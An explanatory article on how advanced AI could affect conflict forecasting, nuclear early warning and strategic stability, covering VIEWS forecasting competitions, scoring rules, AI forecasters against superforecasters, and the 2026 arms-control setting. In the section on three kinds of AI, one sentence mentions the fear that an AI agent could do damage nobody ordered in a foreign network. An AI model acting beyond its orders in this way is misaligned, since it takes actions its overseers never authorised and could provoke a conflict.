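# How advanced AI could affect crisis prediction, international cooperation and strategic stability in the 2020s

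## What crisis warning and strategic stability are

Crisis warning means detecting, early enough to act, that a confrontation between states is coming or that an attack has begun. Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first. Both depend on what leaders know, how much time they have and whether they trust their own forces to survive, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change all three. Advanced AI here means the machine-learning systems of the 2020s, especially language models and the software agents built on them, and their expected successors. The question is whether it makes it harder or easier for states to see crises coming, handle them and cooperate on problems that none can solve alone.

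The literature does not settle whether AI will strengthen or weaken strategic stability. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that militaries have only begun to bring AI into the nuclear domain, so nobody has the evidence for an empirical answer, and one can build a logical case for either side. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on weapons, is more alarmed. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he expects AI-enabled warfare to shorten the time for human judgement and leaders under stress to rely too heavily on machine output. Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees that nuclear risks have grown but considers AI one of the few subjects on which rival nuclear powers might still reach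 an agreement.

### Forecasts and alarms

A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a threat to core interests, little time to act and a raised chance of war. Warning of one can come months ahead or minutes before missiles land, and these are very different tasks. Conflict forecasting means estimating the probability or intensity of future political violence, weeks to years ahead. Early warning means detecting an attack already under way, such as a missile launch, in time to respond. (Aid agencies often call their forecasts "early warning" too; the military sense is the one that matters for nuclear weapons.)

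The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted days and came to include Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistani territory. Perry World House calls it a rare instance of conventional conflict among nuclear powers. A forecaster in January of that year had no attack to detect, because the two governments had not yet made the decisions that led to it. She could only start from the base rate, which is how often such wars happen, and adjust it for signs particular to that year. If she had put the chance of war at 5 percent, the war would not have proved her wrong. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether the events to which she gives 5 percent happen about one time in twenty.

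The best-known case of early warning is a false alarm from 1983, when the Soviet system Oko showed an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported it to his superiors as a malfunction, and he was right. Horowitz judges that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine over his own judgement. Petrov had minutes to work out whether missiles were in the air, a question that had one true answer at that moment.

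Forecasting crises and detecting nuclear attacks are different enough that success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. A government that receives a bad forecast may waste diplomatic effort or miss a chance to prevent a conflict, but it can revise its view next month. If leaders believe a false alarm of a nuclear attack, they could start a nuclear war by mistake, and if they dismiss a real attack, they could lose the forces they would retaliate with. Forecasters can also learn from a long but messy record of past wars. No comparable record of nuclear attacks exists, so a launch-detecting algorithm would have to train on simulated ones, as Horowitz points out.

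### Strategic stability and the fear of striking second

A crisis is stable when fear of the other side's first strike gives nobody a reason to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling gave this idea its standard form. Strategists worried about instability in the early 1950s because the United States kept its nuclear bombers on a few densely packed airfields, where a Soviet surprise attack could catch them on the ground. American planners therefore had a reason to send the bombers off at the first sign of an attack. Soviet planners could work this out, which gave them a reason to strike sooner. War could start this way even if neither side wanted it.

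Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, removes the fear. Suppose a state has 100 missiles and its rival could destroy 95 of them by surprise. In a crisis, that state must use its missiles early or expect to lose them. If the rival could find and hit only 20, the state can wait, and the rival knows that an attack would bring up to 80 missiles in return. The two cases differ only in how many missiles would survive. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers to help them survive, which is why the prospect of AI-aided surveillance that could find them causes concern.

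Horowitz's argument depends on how confident a government is in its second strike. He predicts from theory that a government sure its forces would survive an attack has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI in order to react faster, while one that fears a disarming attack may be tempted to. If he is right, the same technology could be fairly harmless in one country's arsenal and dangerous in another's.

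Stability in the narrow sense does not rule out war, because a state may still deliberately choose war if it sees no other way to protect a core interest. Some critics add that nuclear stability can encourage fighting without nuclear weapons, since each side feels sure that the other will not use them. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox.

The term also has wider senses. Many authors add the absence of pressure to build up arms to the narrow sense. A broader usage means that nuclear powers are not fighting one another at all, and the broadest means an international situation unlikely to produce a war. American officials usually keep to the narrow meaning, Russian officials use all of them, and China has at times not accepted that the concept applies to it. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) records that Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and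 Donald Trump committed themselves to "maintaining strategic stability" when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The text does not define the phrase, and their governments have not used it in the same way.

The nuclear policy scholar James Acton links the narrow sense of strategic stability to the arms race. He argues that both come from the worry that an adversary might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, but that they differ in how long states have to respond. Leaders may decide to pre-empt within minutes or days. Raising the alert level of nuclear forces takes hours to days, moving weapons to new places (as the Soviet Union did in Cuba in 1962) takes months to years, and building a larger arsenal takes years. AI could matter on any of these timescales. Software that speeds up launch detection matters for decisions made within minutes, while the mere expectation that a rival will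 one day track submarines with AI matters for what a state decides to build now.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. The security dilemma arises when one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. The "Golden Dome" missile defence that Trump announced in January 2025 is an example. Its builders can regard it as defensive, but a rival has to consider that it might also stop whatever missiles had survived an American first strike, and may build more missiles for that reason.

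Openness does not always help. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, so that each could see the other was not preparing a surprise attack. Moscow refused, arguing that the pictures could help an attacker. The objection was serious, because information that reassures a state about its rival's intentions can also help it choose targets.

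### Three things called AI

People have tended to use "AI" only for what computers cannot yet do. Horowitz gives the example of chess. People expected that a machine able to win at chess would be intelligent, but once one had won, they considered it just programming. This habit confuses the argument, and in the debate about war the term refers to at least three different things.

Pattern-recognition systems learn one task from data, such as spotting a missile launch in satellite images, tracking a submarine through a noisy sea or estimating the chance of violence in a province next month. Horowitz limits his analysis to algorithms built for specific tasks like these. Arguments about false alarms from automated sensors, hidden missiles becoming visible and statistical conflict forecasts mostly depend on this kind of AI. States have also automated parts of their nuclear systems without machine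 learning since the 1960s. Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, was one example, so its false alarm in 1983 is evidence about the danger of relying on computers in general.

Language models are trained on huge amounts of writing to produce text and, increasingly, plans and computer code. An AI agent, usually built on such a model, uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. These systems might summarise the intelligence a president reads or draft the president's options. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will receive a list of algorithm-generated responses that leaves out creative, human-centred ones. Researchers also use language models to play national leaders in experiments. Some people fear that an agent will do damage nobody ordered in a foreign network.

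Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions differ, and people disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. The most dramatic arguments in this field concern AGI, for instance that a state might attack a rival to keep it from building AGI first. These arguments can apply even if AGI does not exist, as long as leaders believe that it is close and that whoever has it will dominate. Kimball quotes a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they might be close to automating AI research itself. A defence ministry could act on such a warning whether or not it proved correct.

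Evidence about one of these does not carry over easily to another. Finding that a language model escalates in a war game tells us little about a launch detector's error rate, and a reliable launch detector would not ease a race for AGI. The main exception is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for its errors. Because it is a weakness of the users, it can appear with any system they have come to trust. Perry World House makes the related point that the military effects of AI depend more on training, doctrine and routine than on what a given model can do.

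### The nuclear setting of 2026

AI is entering this field as older means of managing nuclear danger disappear. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year and that Trump did not follow up. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) said that the world was without binding limits on the two largest arsenals for the first time in more than half a century.

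The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. By the time the treaty's caps expired in February, each side had long been judging the other's compliance largely from its own intelligence.

Three months later, on 22 May 2026, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference closed without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Under the 1970 treaty, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers undertake to pursue disarmament. Its 191 parties review it every five years. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the last efforts at consensus failed because of disagreement over a paragraph on Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear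 disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talk about disarmament.

The drafts show more about how the conference treated AI than the final dispute does. The first draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to reducing the risks that emerging technologies bring to them. The fourth and last draft contained neither reference and did not call for a successor to New START. It kept a milder mention of discussions on the risks and benefits of new technologies. Even without the dispute over Iran, adopting that text would not have endorsed human control.

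The Italian outlet Startmag, citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, up from 600 in 2025, and is modernising its forces faster than any other country. In July 2026 China carried out a missile test in the Pacific, its third there after one in the 1980s and one in 2024. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the global total in January 2026 at 12,187 warheads, of which China holds about 5 percent and the United States and Russia together about 86 percent. It also estimates that military stockpiles worldwide grew by about 130 warheads in a year, far more than China's 20. Still, the war in Ukraine and American concern about the Chinese build-up were among the obstacles to extending New START. Beijing refuses three-way reduction talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is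 so much smaller than theirs.

President Emmanuel Macron also announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal. SIPRI (2026) finds that states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power even as the risks of miscalculation and escalation rise. The Shenzhen declaration of November promises a dialogue among China, Russia and the United States on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention arms-reduction talks, and Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The promise is better than nothing, but it does not replace the caps or the inspections.

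AI can help or harm at several points as a dangerous confrontation unfolds, roughly in this order. Analysts try to forecast the confrontation. A sensor raises an alarm, and someone has to judge whether the threat is real. Leaders decide what to do, usually with less time than they would like. The rivals bargain over the crisis or the shift in power behind it, and if they reach an agreement, each has to find out whether the other is keeping it.

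## How AI forecasts conflict and whether governments act on the forecasts

Governments can now get forecasts of war from two kinds of AI. Statistical systems trained on records of past violence estimate how many people will die in fighting in each country over the coming months. Language models use news reports to estimate the probability of almost any event a user asks about, and in 2026 they caught up with the best human forecasters on general questions about world events. Neither has been shown to reliably predict the start of a new war. Governments have also sometimes failed to act on warnings that turned out to be right.

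### From event records to predicted deaths

The main public system is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). According to Uppsala University's *The VIEWS research consortium*, VIEWS issues forecasts every month for up to three years ahead. The forecasts cover every country, and for Africa and the Middle East they also cover grid squares half a degree wide, or about 55 km near the equator.

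A forecast starts with a record of past violence. VIEWS gets this mainly from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose researchers use news and other reports to note when and where organised violence killed people, and how many. VIEWS then adds up the deaths for each country or square in each month. It usually forecasts deaths in "state-based" conflict, in which at least one side is a government. This includes civil wars as well as wars between states.

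Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, consider the recorded places and death tolls of violence accurate enough for forecasting. They worry more about violence missing from the record because no journalist reports it, since it is hard to know how much there is or where it is concentrated.

Predictors are facts about each place that might help forecast violence there. Recent deaths in the area are the most useful. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a progress report to one of the project's funders, also lists measures of infant mortality, school enrolment and women's political power, along with event data from another project, ACLED.

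A computer then looks for patterns in decades of this data, often with decision trees. A tree sorts past cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone died in fighting in the area the month before, until the cases in each group have similar outcomes. The forecast for a new case is based on the outcomes in the group it falls into. A single tree tends to pick up coincidences in the past data, so a "random forest" averages the forecasts of many trees, each built from a different sample of the data.

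Mittermaier and colleagues' model first estimates the chance that anyone will die in conflict in a given map square in a given month. Then, using only past cases in which people did die, it estimates how many deaths there would be if there were any. Combining the two estimates gives a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. Because data arrive late and the model has to forecast a whole year at once, its forecast for December 2018 could use no data from after October 2017.

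Forecasting a range of possible death tolls is more useful than forecasting a single number. Suppose one country has a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths next month and a 99 percent chance of none, while another will have one or two, most likely one. Both can average 1.2 deaths, but only the first country might need an envoy. Most older systems gave only the average.

ConflictForecast, a system run by economists, uses news text to forecast conflict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes how an algorithm sorted more than 6 million newspaper articles into 15 topics by finding words that tend to occur together. A random forest then uses the topics in a country's news alongside its history of violence. News text is useful because it can change before anyone has died. In a country at peace, the record of deaths is all zeros, so it can't show whether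 tension is growing.

ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) also records clashes and protests in which nobody died. Its forecasting tool, the Conflict Alert System, predicts the number of violent events in the next few months, whereas VIEWS predicts deaths. This difference matters when comparing the two, because if border skirmishes double but kill nobody, a forecast of more events and a forecast of no deaths would both be right.

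### Scoring a forecast

The standard score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). A forecaster who put the chance of war between India and Pakistan in 2025 at 5 percent would score (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, on that question. If there had been no war, she would have scored 0.0025.

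It is easy to get a good-looking score when forecasting rare events. If wars start in 10 of 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), a forecaster who always puts the chance at zero gets a Brier score of 0.0100, and one who always gives the base rate of 1 percent gets 0.0099. Both scores are close to 0, the perfect score, but neither forecaster has identified where a war will start. A forecasting system's score therefore means little unless it beats simple rules like these.

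Forecasts of death tolls need a measure that reflects the size of the error, because a forecast of 90 deaths is much better than a forecast of none if 100 people die. VIEWS uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Hegre and colleagues describe as a generalisation of the Brier score. Lower scores are better. For every possible death toll, the CRPS takes the forecast probability that deaths will be no higher than that, compares it with what happened, squares the difference and adds up the results. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error, so a forecast of 10 deaths scores 20 if 30 people die.

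### How the VIEWS competition turned out

VIEWS organised a forecasting competition in 2023 with money from the German foreign ministry. Thirteen teams entered 24 models. Using data up to April 2024, they forecast a range of possible death tolls from state-based conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Because one year is a short test, they also produced forecasts for 2018 to 2023, using only data available before each year began. The models ranged from simple curves fitted to each country's past deaths to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models.

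The organisers compared the entries with some deliberately crude forecasts. The published version of their paper, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025), reports how the crude forecasts did at the country level.

| Simple forecast | How it works | Average CRPS, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No deaths anywhere | 56.84 |
| No change | Repeats the last known month, with a little uncertainty | 158.16 |
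| Conflictology | Treats each of the country's last 12 months as equally likely to recur | 49.36 |
| World history | Draws random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.17 |

The zero forecast's score, about 57, equals the average number of deaths per country per month, because a forecast of zero misses by exactly the number who died. Conflictology, the best of the four, had an error only about 13 percent lower. The no-change forecast did badly mostly because of its errors for 2023. It carried forward the deaths of October 2022, when the war in northern Ethiopia was extremely bloody, but a truce in November ended most of that fighting.

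In 2022, conflictology scored slightly worse than a forecast of no deaths anywhere. Fighting had declined in Afghanistan and Yemen, so their recent past was a poor guide, and Ukraine's previous twelve months gave little sign of a full-scale invasion.

The sophisticated models did not clearly do better than Conflictology. PRIO reported in February 2025, partway through the test year, that Conflictology led the rankings both for countries and for the smaller squares. A model by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius, which estimates how countries move between states of peace and conflict, was close behind at the country level. The organisers had added Conflictology late, on the advice of the scoring committee, so they did not require entrants to beat it. One team had entered a model based on the same idea from the start.

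The models look better on past years. Mittermaier and colleagues, whose entry was among the closest challengers for the smaller squares, find that it consistently beat the simple forecasts on those years, though by small margins. They argue that the margins understate the improvement because fewer than 0.4 percent of squares have any deaths in an average month, so even a much better forecast for the violent places barely changes the overall average. When they added known amounts of error to simulated forecasts, small differences in score reflected sizeable differences in quality. In countries and years with some violence, their models clearly outperformed the simple ones.

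This is a fair defence, but the live ranking deserves more weight than results on past years, because nobody can adjust a model to fit deaths that have not happened yet. A few large wars can still decide a ranking that covers several months, though. Machine learning probably helps to forecast how existing conflicts will develop, but by less than the complexity of the models would suggest.

### Why continuing wars are easier to predict

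In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. According to Hegre and colleagues, even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks of conflict in places that had been peaceful.

Conflict forecasting models get most of their accuracy from data on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports how an earlier version of VIEWS performed with different sets of predictors. It uses average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when violence later occurs in the places a model ranked as most dangerous. A baseline version scored 0.049. Adding the history of conflict raised this to 0.225, and the complete system, with all its other predictors, reached only 0.277. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a model that uses only past patterns of violence in space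 and time. Its average precision was higher than that of the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three types of violence tested.

Once a war has started, the armed groups exist, they have weapons, and at least one side prefers fighting to the terms on offer. Analysts usually cannot measure any of this directly, but last month's deaths reflect all of it. Before a war, analysts have to rely on conditions such as poverty or weak government, which change slowly. These can identify a country at risk but are of very little use in predicting whether war will come this year or in ten years. Mittermaier and colleagues add that very similar conditions lead to war in one place and peace in another, so no known combination of causes is enough to predict war.

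Conflict also depends on the decisions of a few people, and even a perfect record of economic and social conditions would not include a decision that a president has yet to make. This is a particular problem for forecasting confrontations between nuclear powers, because a handful of leaders decide and there have been very few such wars to learn from. A system that predicts civil wars in Africa well could still offer almost no guidance about a conflict over Taiwan.

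### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should raise the estimated probability of war. In the earlier example of 1,000 country-years with 10 new wars, a hypothetical system might raise a flag before 80 percent of the wars and wrongly flag 5 percent of the peaceful years. A real system with this accuracy would be impressive.

The system flags 8 of the 10 wars. It also flags 5 percent of the 990 peaceful years, which is about 50. Of roughly 58 flags, then, 8 are right, so a flag means about a 14 percent chance of war. In symbols:

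P(war | flag) = P(flag | war) × P(war) / P(flag) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14

The vertical bar means "given". People often confuse the 80 percent, which is the share of wars that the system catches, with the 14 percent, which is the share of its flags that are correct. The second figure is much lower because peaceful years outnumber wars by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

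Catching more wars would barely make the system's flags more reliable. If it caught all 10, the chance of war after a flag would rise only to about 17 percent. If it still caught 8 but wrongly flagged only 2.5 percent of peaceful years, the chance would be about 24 percent.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. This one raises the estimated risk of war from 1 percent to 14 percent, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.2 percent. Suppose an envoy's mission costs $5 million and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a war that would do $1 billion of damage. On average, the mission would prevent $14 million of damage at a 14 percent risk but only $1 million at a 1 percent risk, so it is worth its cost only after a flag. A military response to the same flag would be much harder to justify, since it costs more and might cause the war.

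The officials who receive the flags may see it differently. The world has about 200 countries, so 1,000 country-years is about five years. They would get 11 or 12 flags a year, of which one or two would be right. After a few years, many would stop reading them. Successful prevention also makes the forecasts look less accurate, because if an envoy stops a war, the flag that prompted her mission counts as a false alarm.

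### Language models against expert forecasters

Language models forecast more like human analysts do. They search for information, work out how often similar events have happened and adjust that estimate for the specific case. They can also answer questions for which nobody has built a special dataset, such as whether two governments will hold talks before a given date.

In 2024, AI models were clearly worse at forecasting than skilled people. *ForecastBench* (2024) tests models against the general public and "superforecasters", people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. It asks only about future events, because a model may have read the answer to an older question during training. In the first round, the models did significantly worse than the median superforecaster estimate. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional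 forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

AI systems quickly closed the gap with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, suggested that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on its questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

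The best forecasting systems add other components to a language model. They may divide a question among models from different companies and have them debate the answer, or buy data that ordinary models cannot access. Developers can also give a system only the information available before a past event and see how changing its instructions would have changed its forecast. People cannot redo their own forecasts this way because they already know the outcome.

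Speed may be AI's larger advantage. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster used to think that human judgement, gained from living in the world, would keep people ahead, but he now believes that people often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do.

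He is also cautious about what the victories prove, despite his ties to the industry. Parity on ForecastBench means only that the difference between AI and skilled humans was not statistically significant, which does not show that they are equal. He compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. Luck affects the result of any single tournament. Preseen, for example, came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer. The Cup was also open to all, and winning it is not the same as beating Metaculus's selected professionals on the same questions.

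For crisis warning, the bigger problem is the subject matter of the questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises ForecastBench for including questions about chess players' ratings. A Metaculus series for AI forecasters includes questions about podcast rankings. ForecastBench does take some questions from ACLED's records, but these typically ask whether a country will see more violence of some kind than its recent average, so they mostly test forecasts of existing conflicts. It is unclear how many of the Cup's questions concerned war, and its ranking combines results from all subjects, so an AI could win by being very good at forecasting elections and data centres and average at forecasting war.

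A tournament would need many war questions to settle this. If war breaks out in one case out of a hundred, a hundred questions would include about one outbreak, and any forecaster who happened to give that case a high probability would seem exceptionally skilled. Researchers could combine several years of tournaments, but the models change so fast that the results would apply to models no longer in use.

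Governments also need conditional forecasts, which AI has not yet mastered. For example, a foreign minister may want to know how likely war is if she sends troops to an ally's border, and how likely it is if she does not. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to the blog's author thought AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters. A new test is under way.

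Even a good conditional forecast may not show a minister whether sending troops would make war more or less likely. Governments tend to send troops when they already fear an attack, so deployments may coincide with wars they did not cause. A model trained on this pattern could estimate a higher risk of war with troops than without, even if the troops would in fact deter an attack. To be useful to the minister, the model would have to estimate the effect of the deployment itself, which is difficult because no crisis can be observed both with and without one.

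### When leaders do not act

A forecast can fail to change policy because people disbelieve it, because it does not tell them what to do, or because nobody has set aside money to act on it. For example, the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine were correct but met with disbelief. Those warnings came from intelligence agencies rather than a forecasting model.

From the autumn of 2021, American officials told allies that Russia might be preparing a large-scale invasion of Ukraine. President Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow in November to warn the Russian government against it. The US government also published an unusual amount of its intelligence. On 18 February 2022, six days before the attack, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

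Britain largely shared the American view, but France and Germany had serious doubts. All four governments could see the Russian troops but disagreed about what Putin meant to do with them, since a build-up on that scale could also have been an attempt to extract concessions. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the French services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost. Many Europeans also remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, which made them slower to trust secret evidence from Washington.

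Bayes' rule helps to explain how allies could look at the same evidence and disagree. If the troop movements were ten times as likely when Putin planned to invade as when he was bluffing, an ally who had thought the chance of invasion was 30 percent should have raised it to 81 percent. One who started at 5 percent should have raised it to only about 34 percent, and could reasonably still think a bluff was more likely. An AI forecast would have been one more piece of evidence for allies who started with different estimates. It might have helped if both sides already trusted the system's record, though no system has a long record on events like this one.

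Ukraine's leaders had another reason for caution. In late January, President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. Warning the public is itself harmful, and a government that does it too early may help the enemy. The warnings still gave Western governments time to prepare sanctions and send some weapons, and made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine for starting the war. They did not stop the invasion, and a more accurate forecast probably would not have stopped it either.

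How far governments act on statistical forecasts is harder to establish. PRIO reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning, but its researchers rarely learn how because of political sensitivities. They cannot tell which decisions, if any, it has changed, and even an accurate forecast achieves nothing if officials would have done the same without it. Governments have also begun to buy forecasts from language-model companies. One such company, Mantic, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

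In Somalia, forecasters warned of severe hunger for many months before the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011, yet much of the aid money came only after the declaration. A later study estimated that about 258,000 people died. Aid agencies have tried to prevent such delays through "anticipatory action", in which an agency sets a threshold, agrees a plan and reserves the money beforehand. When a forecast crosses the threshold, the agency releases the money without waiting to convince donors.

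There is some evidence that this works for floods. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh shortly before a forecast flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople et al., 2021) compared these households with similar ones that had received nothing. Those with the money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. The comparison shows that the cash helped, but it does not by itself show how much of the benefit came from paying early, since the same sum sent after the flood would have helped too.

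Automatic payments are harder to use for conflict than for floods, because an armed group may change its plans if it learns that money or attention is about to arrive in a district. The payment threshold also has to allow for the false alarms that come with forecasting rare events. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with VIEWS on a fund that would release money when forecasts of conflict point to a food crisis. PRIO says it generally doesn't know how others use its forecasts, but it describes this fund as the notable exception because the plan is to write the forecasts into the decision procedure. The fund had not yet opened when PRIO reported on it in February 2026.

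## How AI could make crises harder to foresee

AI may make conflict harder to foresee even if it improves forecasting methods. It could change how states fight, which would make past wars a poorer guide to future ones. A forecast that leaders take seriously can also change what they do. If many governments consult the same few language models, they may all miss the same warning. Generative AI also lets almost anyone spread large amounts of false evidence during a crisis, including fake images, voices and text. Only this last problem has appeared on a large scale, in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 and in the 2026 war with Iran. Nobody has publicly shown that a fake changed a government's decision to use force in either conflict.

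### When past wars are a poor guide

A model trained on past wars fails when states start preparing for war in ways that leave different signs. Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the model's training data no longer resemble the conditions people use it in.

The hypothetical warning system from the previous section flagged 80 percent of coming wars and 5 percent of peaceful years. Suppose it works by detecting fuel trucks and field hospitals on their way to a border, and half of all attackers then switch to long-range drones and cyberattacks, which need no such build-up. The system would still flag 80 percent of the old kind of war, but only 5 percent of the new kind, the same rate as for peaceful years. Overall it would catch about 43 percent of wars, and the chance of war after a flag would fall from 14 percent to 8 percent. The system would still look just as accurate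 when tested on past wars, and with only about two new wars a year in the example, its users might take years to notice the decline.

Past crises helped observers predict that India would strike Pakistan in May 2025, but not how the two countries would fight. Most observers, including the political scientist Christopher Clary, had expected India to strike after the terrorist attack that April, because it had done so after attacks in 2016 and 2019. But the conflict had several features that no model could have learned from earlier fighting between India and Pakistan. *Four Days in May* (2025), Clary's early reconstruction for the Stimson Center, lists India's first use of cruise missiles against Pakistan, Pakistan's first use of conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India, and the first drone warfare between the two countries.

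AI could make such shifts more frequent by speeding up weapons research. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has advanced as far as it normally would in a century. They also ask whether scientists could make important discoveries inside a data centre, where a rival's intelligence services would see very little. SLDinfo's commentary on the paper, *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management* (2026), concludes that planners would not know whether a weapon would stay useful for five years or fifty.

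The tenfold figure is an assumption, however, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. They quote researchers who think AI might even slow science down by making flawed theories more useful. Once a new sensor has been designed on a computer, engineers must still build it and test it at sea, and rivals can watch for that.

Language models may account for new weapons better than statistical systems, since they can read about a drone programme before the drones have been used in a war. SCSP (2025), an American think tank that promotes AI for strategic warning, cites reports that commercial AI systems predicted events leading up to the invasion of Ukraine. But a language model, like a human analyst, will still have few cases from which to estimate how often a new kind of attack leads to war.

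### Warnings that change events

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of war can affect the events it predicts. If those planning the war learn of the forecast, they may call off the war or hide their preparations better.

In 1995 American satellites photographed India's preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Washington confronted the Indian government, which put off the test. When India did test in May 1998, it surprised American intelligence. The engineers had done much of their work at night, and the 1995 confrontation had made the test harder to foresee by teaching them what the satellites could see.

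A potential victim can also react. According to press reports cited by the Stimson Center, Pakistani authorities reduced the number of people in buildings that India might hit before India's strikes in May 2025. India later claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists, but Clary doubts this because Pakistan had so much warning. Anyone who had correctly predicted the strikes could still have badly overestimated the deaths.

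AI would make this problem more common by making good forecasts cheap and widely available. An intelligence agency can keep its own estimate secret from a rival, but the rival can buy access to the same commercial language model the agency uses. The rival's planners could describe several possible troop movements to the model and choose the one for which it gave the lowest probability of an attack. Successful prevention also distorts the training data, because a model retrained on cases where alarming signs were followed by peace may learn that those signs are harmless.

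Governments can limit the damage by keeping their most sensitive forecasts secret. Some preparations are too big to hide, as Russia's build-up around Ukraine was, but small operations that need little preparation are much easier to adapt to a forecast.

### The same error in every capital

Allies who judge a crisis separately can correct one another. Suppose five governments each use a system that misses preparations for an attack one time in five. If the systems' errors are independent, all five will miss the same preparations about once in 3,000 cases. If the governments all use the same model with the same information, all five will miss the preparations in one case out of five.

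Most real situations would fall in between. If n forecasts each have an error variance of σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of their average is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ten forecasts each have an error variance of σ² and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has an error variance of 0.55σ², which is slightly worse than the average of two independent forecasts. Adding more forecasts barely helps, because averaging cannot remove the error they share.

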